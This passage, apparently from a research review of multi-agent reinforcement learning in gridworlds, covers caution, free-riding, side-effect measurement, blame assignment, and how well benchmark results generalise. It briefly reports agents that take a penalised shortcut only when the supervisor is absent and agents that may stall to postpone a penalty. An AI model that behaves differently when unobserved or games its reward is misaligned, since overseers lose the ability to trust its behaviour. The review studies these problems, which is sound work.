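An agent in this game gains by defecting when its partner cooperates, so the game is not a stag hunt. If both agents have reached a zone and the partner cooperates with probability q, cooperation earns 0.5 + 1.5q per step and defection earns 3q, so an ordinary agent should cooperate only when q is below one third. In the stable outcomes, one agent defects and the other still cooperates. The rules don't determine which agent takes which role, and Zhang and Mazumdar attribute the unstable learning they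 observed to this.

The method gives each agent an adversary, a second neural network that chooses the partner's actions in the agent's calculations. The adversary is trained to lower the agent's reward, with a penalty for departing from the partner's actual policy. Computing the penalty requires knowing that policy, so these agents are not independent learners.

In 10 runs of 20,000 episodes each, the cautious agents learned faster and more consistently than agents trained with the same algorithm but no adversaries, whose reward curves varied between runs and sometimes never settled. Two standard algorithms, run five times each, were also unstable. The paper shows these results only as curves and gives no summary figures for this game. Caution mainly stops the agents from competing to be the one who defects. It can raise total reward only modestly, since two cooperators earn a combined 4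 per step, compared with 3.5 for a defector and a cooperator.

Zhang and Mazumdar also prove that their method converges in any game if the agents are cautious and random enough and some technical conditions hold. This would be a notable advance over most guarantees, which depend on the structure of the game. However, they note that some of their experiments fall outside these conditions. The grid experiment is one of them, because it uses a combination of charges that their proof doesn't cover.

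### Caution against free-riding

The second example gives agents a shared goal but penalizes each one for its own effort. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the Overcooked kitchen in which both agents receive 1 point when either picks up an onion and 10 when either puts one in the pot. Each agent also loses 0.2 points for every move and 2 for a collision.

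The proposed method, SRPO, again gives every agent an adversary. Each agent trains with its adversary instead of its real partner, and a KL penalty keeps the adversary's behavior close to that partner's. The comparison method, IPPO, is a widely used form of independent learning that limits how much a policy can change in one update. Both methods had the same number of interactions with the environment.

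In all 30 IPPO runs, one agent learned to avoid moving and collect the reward from its partner's work. When Qu and colleagues paired two such agents in cross-play, they achieved little. SRPO agents both contributed and earned more reward in training, and their reward barely fell with new partners. Free-riding persisted when agents were only slightly cautious, but disappeared as the researchers increased the caution parameter β.

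A small game from the same paper shows how caution discourages free-riding. Both agents receive 1 if at least one of them works, and an agent that works loses 0.4. Working therefore yields 0.6 whatever the partner does, while shirking yields 1 if the partner works and 0 otherwise. Caution lowers the value of shirking because only its payoff is uncertain. A risk-neutral agent should shirk once it is more than 60% sure that its partner will work. At β = 10, the setting Qu and colleagues used in the kitchen, it would have to be 99.8% sure. They also prove that enough caution rules out any given degree of free-riding in symmetric two-player games of this type.

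In the kitchen itself, agents have less incentive to shirk than in this example. If delivering an onion takes 10 moves, the agent that delivers it loses 2 and gains 11. An additional delivery is therefore worthwhile even for an agent that takes the whole loss, unless the two agents get in each other's way. SRPO agents earned more, which also suggests this. Some of the free-riding under IPPO may therefore be a failure to learn how to share a small kitchen rather than a real conflict of interest.

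### Which action depends more on the partner?

Whether optimism or caution helps seems to depend on which action loses more when the partner lets the agent down. Optimism should help when that action is cooperation, as in the stag hunt, and caution should help when it is defection, as in the 5 by 5 game. There, defection can earn 0, whereas cooperation earns at least 0.5 once both agents have reached a zone. In most of the experiments, optimism helps when agents share rewards and fear each other's errors, and caution helps when an agent can gain by shirking or defecting. However, Monster-Hunt and Escalation show that shared rewards do not separate the two cases.

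The following table shows how optimism and caution affect the stag hunt above and the 5 by 5 game, again assuming that both agents in the 5 by 5 game have reached a zone. Here β is 1, which makes the caution much weaker than in either experiment.

| Attitude | Stag hunt: cooperate if the partner's chance of cooperating is | 5 by 5 game: cooperate if the partner's chance of cooperating is |
|---|---|---|
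| Optimistic | above 36% | below 5% |
| Ordinary | above 75% | below 33% |
| Cautious | above 97% | below 82% |

Caution makes cooperation more attractive in the 5 by 5 game and less attractive in the stag hunt, and optimism does the opposite. At Zhang and Mazumdar's setting of β = 5, an agent in the 5 by 5 game would defect only if it were more than 99.99% sure that its partner would cooperate. In the stag hunt, the same agent would give up the hare only if it were nearly certain that its partner would cooperate.

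The result also depends on what "cooperation" means in each task. In the 5 by 5 game and the kitchen, the cautious agent does its share because it does not trust its partner to do so. In the stag hunt and the AFG, the best outcome requires trust, and an agent that does not trust its partner has a safe alternative.

### When caution destroys cooperation

*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where caution harms coordination, using a repeated stag hunt without a grid. It values an uncertain reward at roughly its mean minus β times its standard deviation. A hare gives the same reward whatever the partner does, so this adjustment lowers only the value of the stag. If a shared stag gives a reward of 4, a hare 3 and hunting the stag alone 0, the stag matches the hare when the partner hunts it 75% of the time. Setting β to 0.5 raises that threshold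 to 90%, where the stag's mean reward is 3.6 and its standard deviation is 1.2, so its adjusted value is 3.

The published formula for the new threshold also divides the increase by the difference between the best and worst payoffs. This division does not follow from the paper's definitions and would make the threshold depend on the units of reward. The direction of the effect is right with or without it.

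Ganguly and colleagues mainly study how agents maintain cooperation rather than how they discover it. They assume that both agents already hunt the stag and examine what happens when the partner's behaviour becomes noisy. If the partner cooperates less often than the threshold for a while, an ordinary learner's updates start to favour the hare. The partner then sees less cooperation, and the pair may not recover. Ganguly and colleagues argue that optimistic methods are good at discovering cooperation but remain sensitive to this kind of noise. The AFG experiments with civilians may show the same weakness, since lenient learners had trouble once their early forgiveness had worn off.

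Ganguly and colleagues propose applying caution to the size of each learning step and leaving the rewards alone. The agent keeps a running estimate p of how often its partner cooperates and multiplies its updates by

1/(1 + βp(1 − p)).

If β is 4, the agent learns at 84% of full speed when its partner cooperates 95% of the time. Its learning slows most, to half speed, when the partner is completely unpredictable (p = 0.5) and a single bad result is least informative. The paper reports nearly complete cooperation under heavy partner noise, where ordinary and prosocial learners collapsed. It also reports failures when the partner's behaviour changed too quickly. The method requires the agent to observe its partner's action after each round, which AFG agents in separate chambers cannot always do.

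Too much caution can leave agents worse off even in games where a little helps. In another example from Qu and colleagues, two robots push an object towards a target, and each is penalised for the force it uses. Without caution, each supplies a third of the force needed, because it leaves part of the work to the other. The pair does best overall when each supplies two fifths. In the paper's model with a fixed amount of randomness in the robots' actions, they reach this level when β is 1. As β approaches 2, each robot supplies nearly half. The object gets closer to the target, but when β is above about 1.7, the penalty for the extra force leaves the robots worse off than they would be with no caution.

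### Results that do not fit

Caution also helped in two of Qu and colleagues' other experiments, where rewards are shared and effort carries no penalty. In Tag, two chasers both earn 1 when either touches a runner. SRPO, the cautious method, performed slightly worse than IPPO in training but much better with new partners and against a new runner. In a multi-robot warehouse, robots must deliver goods without colliding. SRPO matched IPPO with the four robots it trained on and did considerably better with ten.

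Both results concern agents that rely too much on the habits of a particular partner, whereas the difficulty in the AFG is escaping a poor joint action. An adversary that departs from those habits gives an agent varied practice, much as partners that avoid blocked states do in Kang and colleagues' method. Caution may therefore have two separate effects. It may change which action looks best to an agent, and it may widen the range of partners the agent has met. Training with a partner that departs from its usual policy as much as the adversary does, but at random, would show how much the second effect contributes.

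The same explanation could apply to an experiment with language models, where the models also had a common goal and the danger also came from a partner's mistakes. Qu and colleagues trained pairs of models to debate school mathematics problems, where each model has to keep its correct answer when its partner offers a wrong one. When they paired models of different sizes, the share of problems that both answered correctly was 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points higher with SRPO than with IPPO.

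The result is weaker in Zhang and Mazumdar's own version of Tag. Over five runs, their cautious chasers earned 36.7 on average (standard deviation 2.7), against 35.5 (standard deviation 4.9) for a standard method. Caution did not noticeably harm performance in this task with shared rewards, but the difference is too small, given the variation across only five runs, to show that it helped.

None of these papers tests optimism and caution on the same grid with both kinds of payoff. The AFG would be a demanding test for caution, because the first agent is guaranteed at least 0 if it brings a blanket but can lose 1 if it brings an explosive. By the calculation at β = 3, cautious agents would choose blankets unless their partners were already almost certain to bring explosives. If they still ended up bringing two explosives, the cause would have to be their varied practice rather than how they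 value risk.

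## Do these tasks measure harm to others?

A risky choice can lower the team's reward, injure a teammate, or injure someone who has no part in the task. The AFG tracks only the reward. Palmer and colleagues describe debris from an explosive hitting the agent with the extinguisher, but the program represents this only as a lower reward for both agents. An explosion does not affect the civilians, even if they are standing next to the fire.

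Researchers cannot infer the number of injuries from the rewards either, because a time-out earns the same −1 as a mismatch and, when rewards are fully stochastic, a mismatch sometimes earns 0.2.

The AFG therefore tests whether agents can agree on a choice when disagreement is penalized. Agents that stop mismatching have learned to avoid a reward of −1, and they would learn the same thing if the penalty represented a broken hose instead of harm to others.

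Safety researchers call a change to the environment or to others a side effect if it is not included in the task reward. In the AFG, an injured civilian would be a side effect, but an injured teammate is not, because the reward includes a penalty for it.

### The price of an injury

Once harm is part of the reward, agents can trade it for effectiveness. Suppose one pair in the deterministic AFG always uses two extinguishers and earns 0.6. A second pair uses two explosives in 90% of episodes and mismatches in the other 10%, so its mean return is

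0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62.

Over 1,000 episodes, the second pair earns 20 more points than the first and hits a teammate 100 times. The second pair's lead is even clearer in the average coordinated reward (0.8 to 0.6), which ignores mismatches.

The risky pair scores higher whenever its share of mismatches is below 0.2/(0.8 + P), where P is the penalty for a mismatch. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero, so the risky pair can still score higher while causing some injuries.

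| Penalty for a mismatch | Share of episodes with an injury that still beats two extinguishers |
|---|---|
| 1 | up to 11% |
| 5 | up to 3.4% |
| 19.2 | up to 1% |
| 199.2 | up to 0.1% |

Raising the penalty also makes the game harder to learn. At a penalty of 19.2, the explosive would average −6.13 with a random partner, compared with −0.07 now. The penalty represents how bad an injury is, but it also determines how strongly learners are pushed away from the best joint action, so a designer cannot change one without changing the other.

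Accepting some risk for a better result is not always wrong, and real fire services do it. But nobody chose the AFG's trade-off between risk and results by judging how much risk was acceptable, because the rewards had to stay within a range that suited the neural networks.

### Scores that the agent does not see

One alternative is to leave the reward unchanged and record harm separately. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives each of its small environments a reward function, which the agent learns from, and a performance function, which the agent never observes. The performance function measures what the designers want, including safety.

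In Leike and colleagues' side-effects environment, an agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. A box stands in the way. On the short route, the agent pushes the box where it can't be moved back, while on a longer route the box can still be moved back. The hidden score subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard learning methods for a million steps each, with 20 random starts, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. With both methods, the agents learned to earn high rewards and ignored what happened to the box.

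They expected this, since nothing in the reward discourages moving the box. In another of their environments, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only when a supervisor is present, which is the case in half of the episodes. Both methods learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away.

The hidden score also weighs harm against speed. It subtracts as much for a box in a corner as for ten extra steps, so if the safe route were more than ten steps longer, an agent that cornered the box would score better. Hiding the score stops agents from training on it but does not remove this trade-off. To avoid choosing how much harm counts against speed, a designer has to report task success and damage as separate numbers.

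Leike and colleagues left out multi-agent problems because they found these harder to specify as gridworlds. They call a task a robustness problem when the reward and the hidden score are identical, and a specification problem when they differ. The AFG has no hidden score separate from its reward, so it would count as a robustness problem.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) reports two numbers, the agent's reward and the damage it causes. A single agent moves around a 26 by 26 grid of living and dead cells that change by fixed rules, and it earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. Fragile green patterns nearby have no effect on the reward. To measure damage to them, the program runs a copy of the level in which the agent does nothing, then compares where the green cells are on average over 1,000 later states of each version.

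Training also penalized some agents for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table shows results for pattern removal, scaled by the maximum possible in each level. "Generators" are cells that keep producing new yellow patterns at random.

| Level type | Penalty per changed cell | Task score | Damage to green patterns | Change to yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
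| Static | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |
| Static | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 | – |
| With generators | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| With generators | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| With generators | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

In static levels, the penalty reduced damage but also moderately reduced task performance. In levels with generators, it backfired because the yellow patterns kept changing by themselves, which gave the agent an incentive to destroy them and restore the starting state. At the highest penalty, the agent did almost nothing, so it would look like the safest agent if judged by damage alone.

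*TanksWorld* (Rivera, Lyons and colleagues, 2020) is an early environment for several agents, in which teams made up of both humans and machines compete against each other. It supports contests with both performance and safety objectives. The paper presents the environment as work in progress and leaves baseline results to a later publication.

### Ranking the objectives and dividing the blame

When several agents cause harm together, a separate score for harm leaves open which agent should change its behaviour. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies robots that do little or no harm alone but do harm in combination. In one example, several warehouse robots carrying large shelves through the same narrow corridor block it for human workers.

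Their method has four steps:

1. Each robot works out the best policy for its own task.
2. A central monitor, which already has a model of the possible harms, calculates the penalty for the robots' combined behaviour.
3. A second program divides that penalty among the robots.
4. Each robot plans again with two ranked objectives. It puts its task first and reduces its share of the penalty only as far as the task allows.

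To divide the penalty, the program asks how much lower it could have been if one robot had acted differently while the others stayed the same. If M is the largest possible penalty, a robot's raw blame is

b = ½ × (M + the reduction that the robot could have achieved),

apart from a tiny constant. The program then scales the raw values so that they add up to the actual penalty.

In firefighters, the formula assigns blame according to who could have avoided the harm, with a minimum share for everyone, regardless of who set off the explosive. Suppose an explosive injures a bystander, for a penalty of 1, while the partner holds a blanket. The agent with the explosive could have prevented the injury by choosing something else, so its raw blame is 1. The partner could not have prevented it, but its raw blame is still ½. After scaling, the first agent gets two thirds of the blame and the second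 gets one third. If the explosive instead hits a teammate holding an extinguisher, each gets half, because either could have prevented the mismatch.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the method in simulated grids with underwater robots near coral, cooks near rubbish bins, and warehouse robots. With half of the robots revising their policies, it reduced the penalty more than the alternatives in all three. They also ran two real robots on a map where some harm was unavoidable:

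| Method | Share of harmful states |
|---|---|
| Task only | 40.3% |
| Blame by a standard credit-assignment rule | 38.9% |
| Reward that includes concern for others | 46.8% |
| Rustagi and Saisubramanian's full method | 10.3% |

The real-robot result is large compared with the standard deviations of 5 to 7 points. The simulations are less convincing as tests of joint harm because their penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, so a single robot always causes at least half as much harm as two. Debris in the AFG is a clearer case of joint harm because only a particular combination of items hurts a teammate.

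The method would not work in the AFG without changes, because it assumes that each robot's task reward depends only on its own actions, whereas the AFG's reward depends on both agents' items. Ranking the task above harm reduction could also do little to protect bystanders. Even if two explosives injured a bystander every time, agents that may not give up any task reward would still choose them, because they earn 0.8 rather than 0.6. The method does let agents give up a set amount of task reward, called slack, to reduce harm, but the slack would have to be at least 0.2 here. The designer again has to decide how much task reward agents may give up to prevent an injury, although this time the decision is explicit.

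Pihlakas (2025), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, argues instead that safety objectives should come first until they reach a set threshold. Pihlakas extended the code of *AI Safety Gridworlds* to support several agents and scores, using themes from biology and economics, such as eating neither too little nor too much. In Food Sharing, two agents share one food tile that only one can use at a time. An agent earns a cooperation score whenever the other eats, and separate scores record food eaten, hunger and movement.

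When the layout changed between episodes, hand-written rules scored 41.5 and agents that moved at random scored −87. Three standard learning methods scored between −82 and −90 after about a million training steps. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, scored 11.4, but in only one test episode. When the layout stayed the same, the best learning agents reached about −4, which means that much of the difficulty came from coping with new layouts.

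The environment records each score separately, but the published tables add them up. A total of −87 could result from both agents going hungry or from one taking all the food, and only the second would be a failure to share. Pihlakas also reports that some agents trained with DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, did notably well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%.

### Requirements in place of penalties

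A designer can also write down what must never happen. *HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) does this for a wildfire task with a firefighter and a medic. Three cells of a 3 by 3 grid are burning, and one of the two victims is in a burning cell. The firefighter must reach every fire and the medic must reach every victim. They must stay within two cells of each other, and the medic may not enter a burning cell until the firefighter has put out the fire there.

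Hsu and colleagues write these rules in a formal logic that can relate the paths of several agents. The safety rule requires the medic to stay out of each burning cell until the firefighter has reached it. The program turns every requirement into a number that is positive when it holds and negative when it does not. The agents' reward is the lowest of these numbers, so putting out fires quickly cannot make up for sending the medic into one.

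This removes one kind of trade-off, but training still maximises an average over episodes, so good results in most of them can outweigh a rare breach. Because only the lowest score counts, a breach can also go unpenalised. By the paper's definitions, a medic standing in a burning cell scores −1, while a victim scores −2 if the medic has come no closer than three cells. In that case, entering the fire need not lower the reward.

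Hsu and colleagues compared their method with PPO, a standard learning method, using rewards they had set by hand. They evaluated the agents after 5,000 training episodes, in 10 runs.

| Grid and method | Steps until all fires are out | Steps until all victims are reached |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3, hand-set reward | 33 | 787 |
| 3 by 3, formal requirements | 19 | 144 |
| 5 by 5, hand-set reward | 63 | not within 10,000 |
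| 5 by 5, formal requirements | 60 | 8,058 |
| 5 by 5, second hand-set reward | 31 | 7,058 |

The last row comes from the paper's appendix. The main comparison leaves out this second reward because it did worse on the small grid. On the larger grid it was faster on both measures, although the difference in rescue time is only about one standard error. The agents were far from mastering the task, since a firefighter can reach all three fires on the small grid in four moves.

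For a study of harm, the more serious gap is that the results omit how often the medic entered a burning cell, so a reader cannot tell whether the agents obeyed the safety rule that shaped their training. The results do cover speed and the distance between the agents, which averaged 2.1 cells on the larger grid with formal requirements and 4.2 with the first hand-set reward.

Another experiment in the same paper does count breaches. Two agents must reach their goals on four maps without colliding. Hsu and colleagues compared their method, which trains agents with formal requirements, with a shield, a program that checks each proposed move and blocks unsafe ones. The shielded agents never collided. Agents trained with formal requirements avoided collisions on two maps but averaged 0.25 and 0.53 collisions on the others, no better than agents trained without requirements or a shield. They were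 much faster than the shielded agents, though, needing 12 steps instead of 75 on the map where they averaged 0.53 collisions. A rule that only shapes the reward therefore gives a weaker guarantee than one that a shield enforces.

The method also requires agents to learn from information about the whole grid and from shared rewards, so it does not suit independent learners.

### Does someone have to list the harms?

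In all of these designs except SafeLife's training penalty, someone must decide beforehand what counts as harm. Leike and colleagues object that spelling out every safety constraint is laborious and brittle, because the list will not carry over to new situations. Wainwright and Eckersley add that there are usually more possible side effects than anyone can name. They would consider it cheating to train an agent with a penalty for the exact damage the test measures.

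One reply is to penalise any change from a baseline. This avoids a list, but the designer has to choose the baseline, and a plausible choice can turn out badly, as SafeLife's generators show. Using what would have happened if the agent had done nothing as the baseline avoids that problem. But if firefighters do nothing, the fire keeps burning, so an agent penalised for departing from that baseline might let it burn. Leike and colleagues raise the same concern about any task in which inaction leads to a bad outcome.

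Another reply is to ask what others lose. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add a term to the agent's reward at the end of an episode. If s is the final state, the last reward becomes

α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × (expected future return of others, starting from s),

where α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent cares about itself and about others, and γ is the discount factor. If an agent walks off with the only key to a shared workshop, its reward falls because the others can no longer get in, even though nobody listed "taking the key" as a harm. In one variant, the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off than at the start but gains nothing for helping them.

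The designer still needs an estimate of what the others want. Civilians in the AFG move at random and have no goals, so someone would have to invent them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also point out that an agent may avoid ending the episode to postpone the penalty. They prove that this cannot happen if there is no discounting and every step has a negative reward. The AFG meets neither condition, so agents could stall in it.

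The real-robot experiment suggests that how well the idea works depends on how it is implemented. The reward with concern for others that Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested adapts this method, and it led to slightly more harm than ignoring side effects. They attribute this to the smaller joint penalty with only two robots, which made each robot less cautious.

The objection seems strongest when a list is used to train agents for the real world. It is weaker when the list is used to test them on a small grid, where the designer created every object and can specify which ones can be damaged. A test based on an incomplete list will miss some harms but still detect the listed ones. Leike and colleagues say that their own environments can likewise reveal a problem without proving that there is none.

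### A version of the firefighting task that records injuries

Adding one rule to the AFG is enough to make harm measurable. When an episode ends at the fire and at least one agent has an explosive, debris covers every open cell within two steps of the fire. The program separately counts the civilians and any teammates with extinguishers in those cells. Neither count affects the reward, so the payoff tables stay the same.

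Agents could avoid hurting civilians without any new action. The episode ends only when both agents stand next to the fire, so one could wait a step away until the area is clear. Each step of waiting reduces the reward by 5%, so two explosives used after a wait of up to five steps are still worth more than two extinguishers used immediately. With ten civilians scattered at random over the 90 cells of the main area and eight open cells within range, a pair that ignored civilians would hit at least one in roughly 60% of episodes.

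An experimenter could then train each method in two ways. In the first, agents receive only the existing reward, which favours the careless use of explosives. This shows how much harm a method causes when its reward doesn't account for civilians. In the second, agents also receive the injury count as a separate signal, with a limit such as one injury per 1,000 episodes. The test could add a fragile object that never appeared in training, such as a parked ambulance, to check whether the agents have learned anything more general than avoiding civilians.

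The results should list fires put out, teammates hit and civilians hit in separate columns, so that readers don't mistake a pair that stalls or always uses blankets for a careful one. Showing that a pair meets the limit would take about 3,000 test episodes with no injuries, about ten times the 320 episodes that Gorsane and colleagues propose for a final score.

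## How far do findings from small grids carry?

The AFG experiments used two maps, three reward tables and one pair of agents at a time. Repeated runs on one map can show that a method works on that map. A claim about a payoff structure needs several maps with the same payoffs, and a claim about coordination in general needs several kinds of task.

### The same payoffs on eight maps

Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) kept the payoffs of a stag hunt fixed and changed the map in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*. Two agents share a 5 by 5 grid with one stag and two plants. An agent that reaches a plant earns 2. If both agents enter the stag's cell in the same step, each earns 25, but an agent that enters it alone gets −1. An agent freezes after its first reward, and the episode ends when both have received one. Each agent therefore makes a single final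 choice, as in the one-shot game, but needs several steps to carry it out.

The eight versions differ in whether the agents start in fixed or random places, whether the stag starts in a fixed or random place, and whether the stag walks towards the nearest agent or wanders at random. Yasir and colleagues trained five pairs of independent learners on each version for 4 million steps.

A pair earns 50 in total if both hunt and 4 if both forage. On five versions, average rewards rose far above 4 without settling at 50, so the pairs hunted in some episodes and foraged in others. On the other three, where the stag wandered at random, the average rarely exceeded 4, so the agents almost always foraged.

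Yasir and colleagues conclude that complexity pushes agents towards the worse equilibrium, but the number of random features does not predict the outcome. Pairs learned to hunt on two versions with two random features and failed on one where only the stag's movement was random. The paper does not explain why they learned to hunt a wandering stag when it started in a random place and they started in fixed corners.

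With these payoffs, hunting is the better choice whenever the partner hunts with a probability above 3/26, or about 12%. Mutual hunting is therefore both the higher-payoff and the risk-dominant equilibrium under the usual definition, although the paper calls mutual foraging risk-dominant.

On the three difficult versions, the agents still foraged after Yasir and colleagues searched for better settings and trained them 12 times as long. The researchers then tried training in two stages, first with no reward for plants and a penalty of 0.5 per step, then with the original rewards. These pairs kept hunting in the second stage, and in tests each agent earned an average of between 8.4 and 15.3 per episode, depending on the version. If no agent ever met the stag alone, those averages would mean that the pairs caught it in 28% to 58% of episodes.

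The researchers also paired trained hunters with trained foragers. Given the measured payoffs, the hunting policy is the better choice once the probability that the partner also uses it passes a threshold of 10% to 19%. So even on the most random map, an agent that knows how to hunt needs only a little confidence that its partner will hunt too.

A single controller moving both agents failed on the same three versions. Mistrust between partners cannot explain that failure, so the main difficulty was probably learning to catch a wandering stag before settling for the plants. A researcher who had used only one of these maps could have concluded that independent learners solve this stag hunt reasonably well or that they cannot solve it, depending on the map.

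### Coordinating is not the same as discovering what to coordinate on

A gridworld with laser beams separates these two difficulties more clearly. *Laser Learning Environment* (Molinghen, Avalos and colleagues, 2024) describes maps crossed by beams of different colours. An agent can block a beam of its own colour by standing in it, so that others can pass. An agent that walks into a beam of another colour dies, which ends the episode and loses the team a point. The team earns one point for each gem, one for each agent that reaches an exit and one more if all of them do. It earns nothing for blocking a beam.

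The hardest standard map has 12 by 13 cells, four agents and four gems, so the highest score is 9. A perfect episode takes about 30 steps, well under the limit of 78. Molinghen and colleagues trained independent Q-learners and two value-factorisation methods for a million steps, with 20 runs each. No method reached 9, and at most half of the agents got out.

The best policy scored 6. The red and yellow agents blocked beams for each other, collected gems and left, while the green and blue agents stayed trapped behind a beam. The two that escaped had mastered blocking a beam for a partner. In a simpler map with two agents, the red agent valued staying in the beam at 2.56 while its partner crossed, and valued stepping out of it below zero. In the harder map, the agents had not discovered that blocking the beams for two more teammates would earn another 3 points.

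Discounting may have made this discovery less attractive, although Molinghen and colleagues do not discuss that possibility. Their learners used a discount factor of 0.95, so if all the rewards arrived at the end, a score of 9 that took at least eight steps longer to reach would be worth less than a score of 6.

Three common additions to the best method did not solve the problem. Replaying surprising experiences more often and passing rewards back over several steps at a time both made the results worse, and a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations made little difference. Molinghen and colleagues suggest that the first two additions made agents too cautious, because death is usually the only feedback an agent gets while exploring near a beam. Replay also had no successes to emphasise, since no episode in any of the 20 runs with it got more than half of the agents out.

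The AFG has the opposite difficulty. Two agents that pick equipment at random bring two explosives in about one episode out of nine, so they experience the best outcome early and often, but they later stop choosing it. NUI-DDQN protects successes the agents have already had. On the laser map it would have no successes to protect, so its good results in the AFG are no reason to expect it to work there.

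### A result that depended on the program

Small grids also let researchers store Q-values in plain tables, which avoids any errors that neural networks would add. *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Atif, Haji and colleagues, 2026) uses such tables to compare independent learners with centralised ones, which keep a value for every joint action. Two predators chase two prey on an 8 by 8 grid. Each agent has five units of stamina per episode and uses one for every cell it moves. In two of the three conditions, either the predators or the prey can move two cells per step.

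The table gives the average number of steps until the predators caught both prey or the episode reached its 200-step limit. Each figure comes from 10 runs of 40,000 episodes.

| Who is faster | Predators | Against independent prey | Against centralised prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Independent | 24.9 | 113.2 |
| Neither | Centralised | 54.4 | 48.6 |
| Predators | Independent | 17.5 | 71.4 |
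| Predators | Centralised | 30.1 | 40.2 |
| Prey | Independent | 22.4 | 96.4 |
| Prey | Centralised | 61.5 | 42.2 |

The January 2026 version of the paper emphasises that episodes were shorter when all four agents learned independently than when both teams were centralised. This held in every run, but the comparison changes the predators' and the prey's methods at once. With the prey's method held constant, independent predators did better than centralised ones against independent prey but worse against centralised prey. A method's advantage therefore depends on the opponent's method. The results don't support the paper's claim that speed and stamina reverse the advantage, because the pattern was the same at all three speeds and stamina did not vary between conditions.

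The low stamina makes the averages harder to interpret. The paper mentions no way to recover stamina, and without recovery an agent can move only five cells in an episode. An average of 113 steps could therefore reflect many episodes in which no agent could still move, rather than slow pursuit.

The training was also too short to support the claim of "exact value estimation". Four agents can occupy 64 cells in about 15 million ways, before counting their stamina, but 40,000 episodes of at most 200 steps provide no more than 8 million steps. The agents therefore never met most situations. The centralised learners had the harder task because they had to evaluate 25 joint actions in each situation, while the independent learners had to evaluate five actions.

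The centralised learners may also have made poor use of the joint values they learned. According to the main text, each agent chose its action by averaging those values over everything its partner might do, much like the rule that limited Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners. The paper's pseudocode instead picks the best joint action directly during training.

Atif and colleagues changed both the title and the claims of their paper between versions. In the January version, they name the way agents coordinate as the main cause of the differences. In the later version, they use 5 by 5 and 8 by 8 grids, train for 200,000 episodes and measure coordination directly. On the larger grid, which method did better depended on how the program broke ties between actions with equal values by default. Such ties are common when the table of values is mostly empty. Atif and colleagues now warn that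 such details need to be controlled even in a setting this simple. They also propose a task in which one predator cannot make a capture alone. In the present task one predator can, so comparing the two methods on it shows little about problems that require teamwork.

### Larger cooperative tasks

Results can change even when the grid grows by one row and column. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested 11 methods on larger and harder cooperative tasks, including several versions of level-based foraging. The table shows average returns over five runs for three of them. QMIX and QPLEX are value-factorisation methods. In MAA2C, agents act separately but learn from a shared estimate of how well the team is doing.

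| Grid and team | QMIX | QPLEX | MAA2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, three agents | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| 9 × 9, three agents | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 12 × 12, two agents | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 20 × 20, five agents | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| 30 × 30, seven agents | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

QMIX nearly mastered the 8 by 8 grid but failed completely on the 9 by 9 grid, which had the same number of agents and food items. QPLEX scored highest on the 12 by 12 grid but earned no reward on the two largest. The larger tasks also have more agents, more food and a wider field of view, so the failures cannot be attributed to grid size alone. Papadopoulos and colleagues mostly used published or default settings rather than tuning each method for each task, which may explain some of the failures.

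Methods designed to explore better did not generally help, which agrees with the laser map results. Three of the four in the study mostly did worse than standard methods, sometimes even where rewards were rare. The fourth was among the best in a simulated warehouse and in a task where agents spread out over several targets.

On Overcooked's Coordination Ring layout, none of the methods produced agents that reliably delivered soup. Yet Kang and colleagues' ordinary self-play agents, described earlier, scored 287 on a layout of the same name. Differences in training, such as extra rewards for intermediate steps, could explain the gap. A benchmark failure therefore applies to a method with particular settings and amount of training, and it can quickly become outdated.

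All 11 methods share information during training, so the study does not show how fully independent learners would cope with larger maps.

### Teams of language models

Agents built on language models can read the rules and make a plan before they act, rather than starting from random moves. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of three and six on two grids where some jobs need several agents at once.

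In one version of Crafter, a game of gathering resources and making tools, one agent can collect wood or stone, but coal takes two agents and iron or diamond takes three. The agents must stand next to the resource with the right tool and collect it in the same step. In a block-pushing task, a block of weight 3 moves only if three agents push the same side together.

Yang and colleagues compared teams whose agents worked without communicating, followed a leader, or spoke in turn before acting. The time agents spent thinking and talking counted against a fixed limit. The table shows average scores in Crafter over five runs.

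| Model and team size | No communication | Leader | Speaking in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, three agents | 809 | 267 | 182 |
| GPT-5.4, six agents | 691 | 230 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, three agents | 147 | 39 | 29 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, six agents | 87 | 142 | 27 |
| Llama-4-Scout, three agents | 30 | 24 | 18 |
| Llama-4-Scout, six agents | 33 | 51 | 20 |

Communication lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 teams, partly because it used up time. Three agents completed about 100 steps without talking but only 54 when they spoke in turn. Communication did improve their plans in one respect, since agents that communicated tried less often to collect something without the required tools. A leader raised the average score of six-agent teams using either of the smaller models.

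Yang and colleagues also report that larger teams are not always better, citing the fall from 809 to 691. With five runs and standard deviations of 406 and 304, that difference could easily be due to chance.

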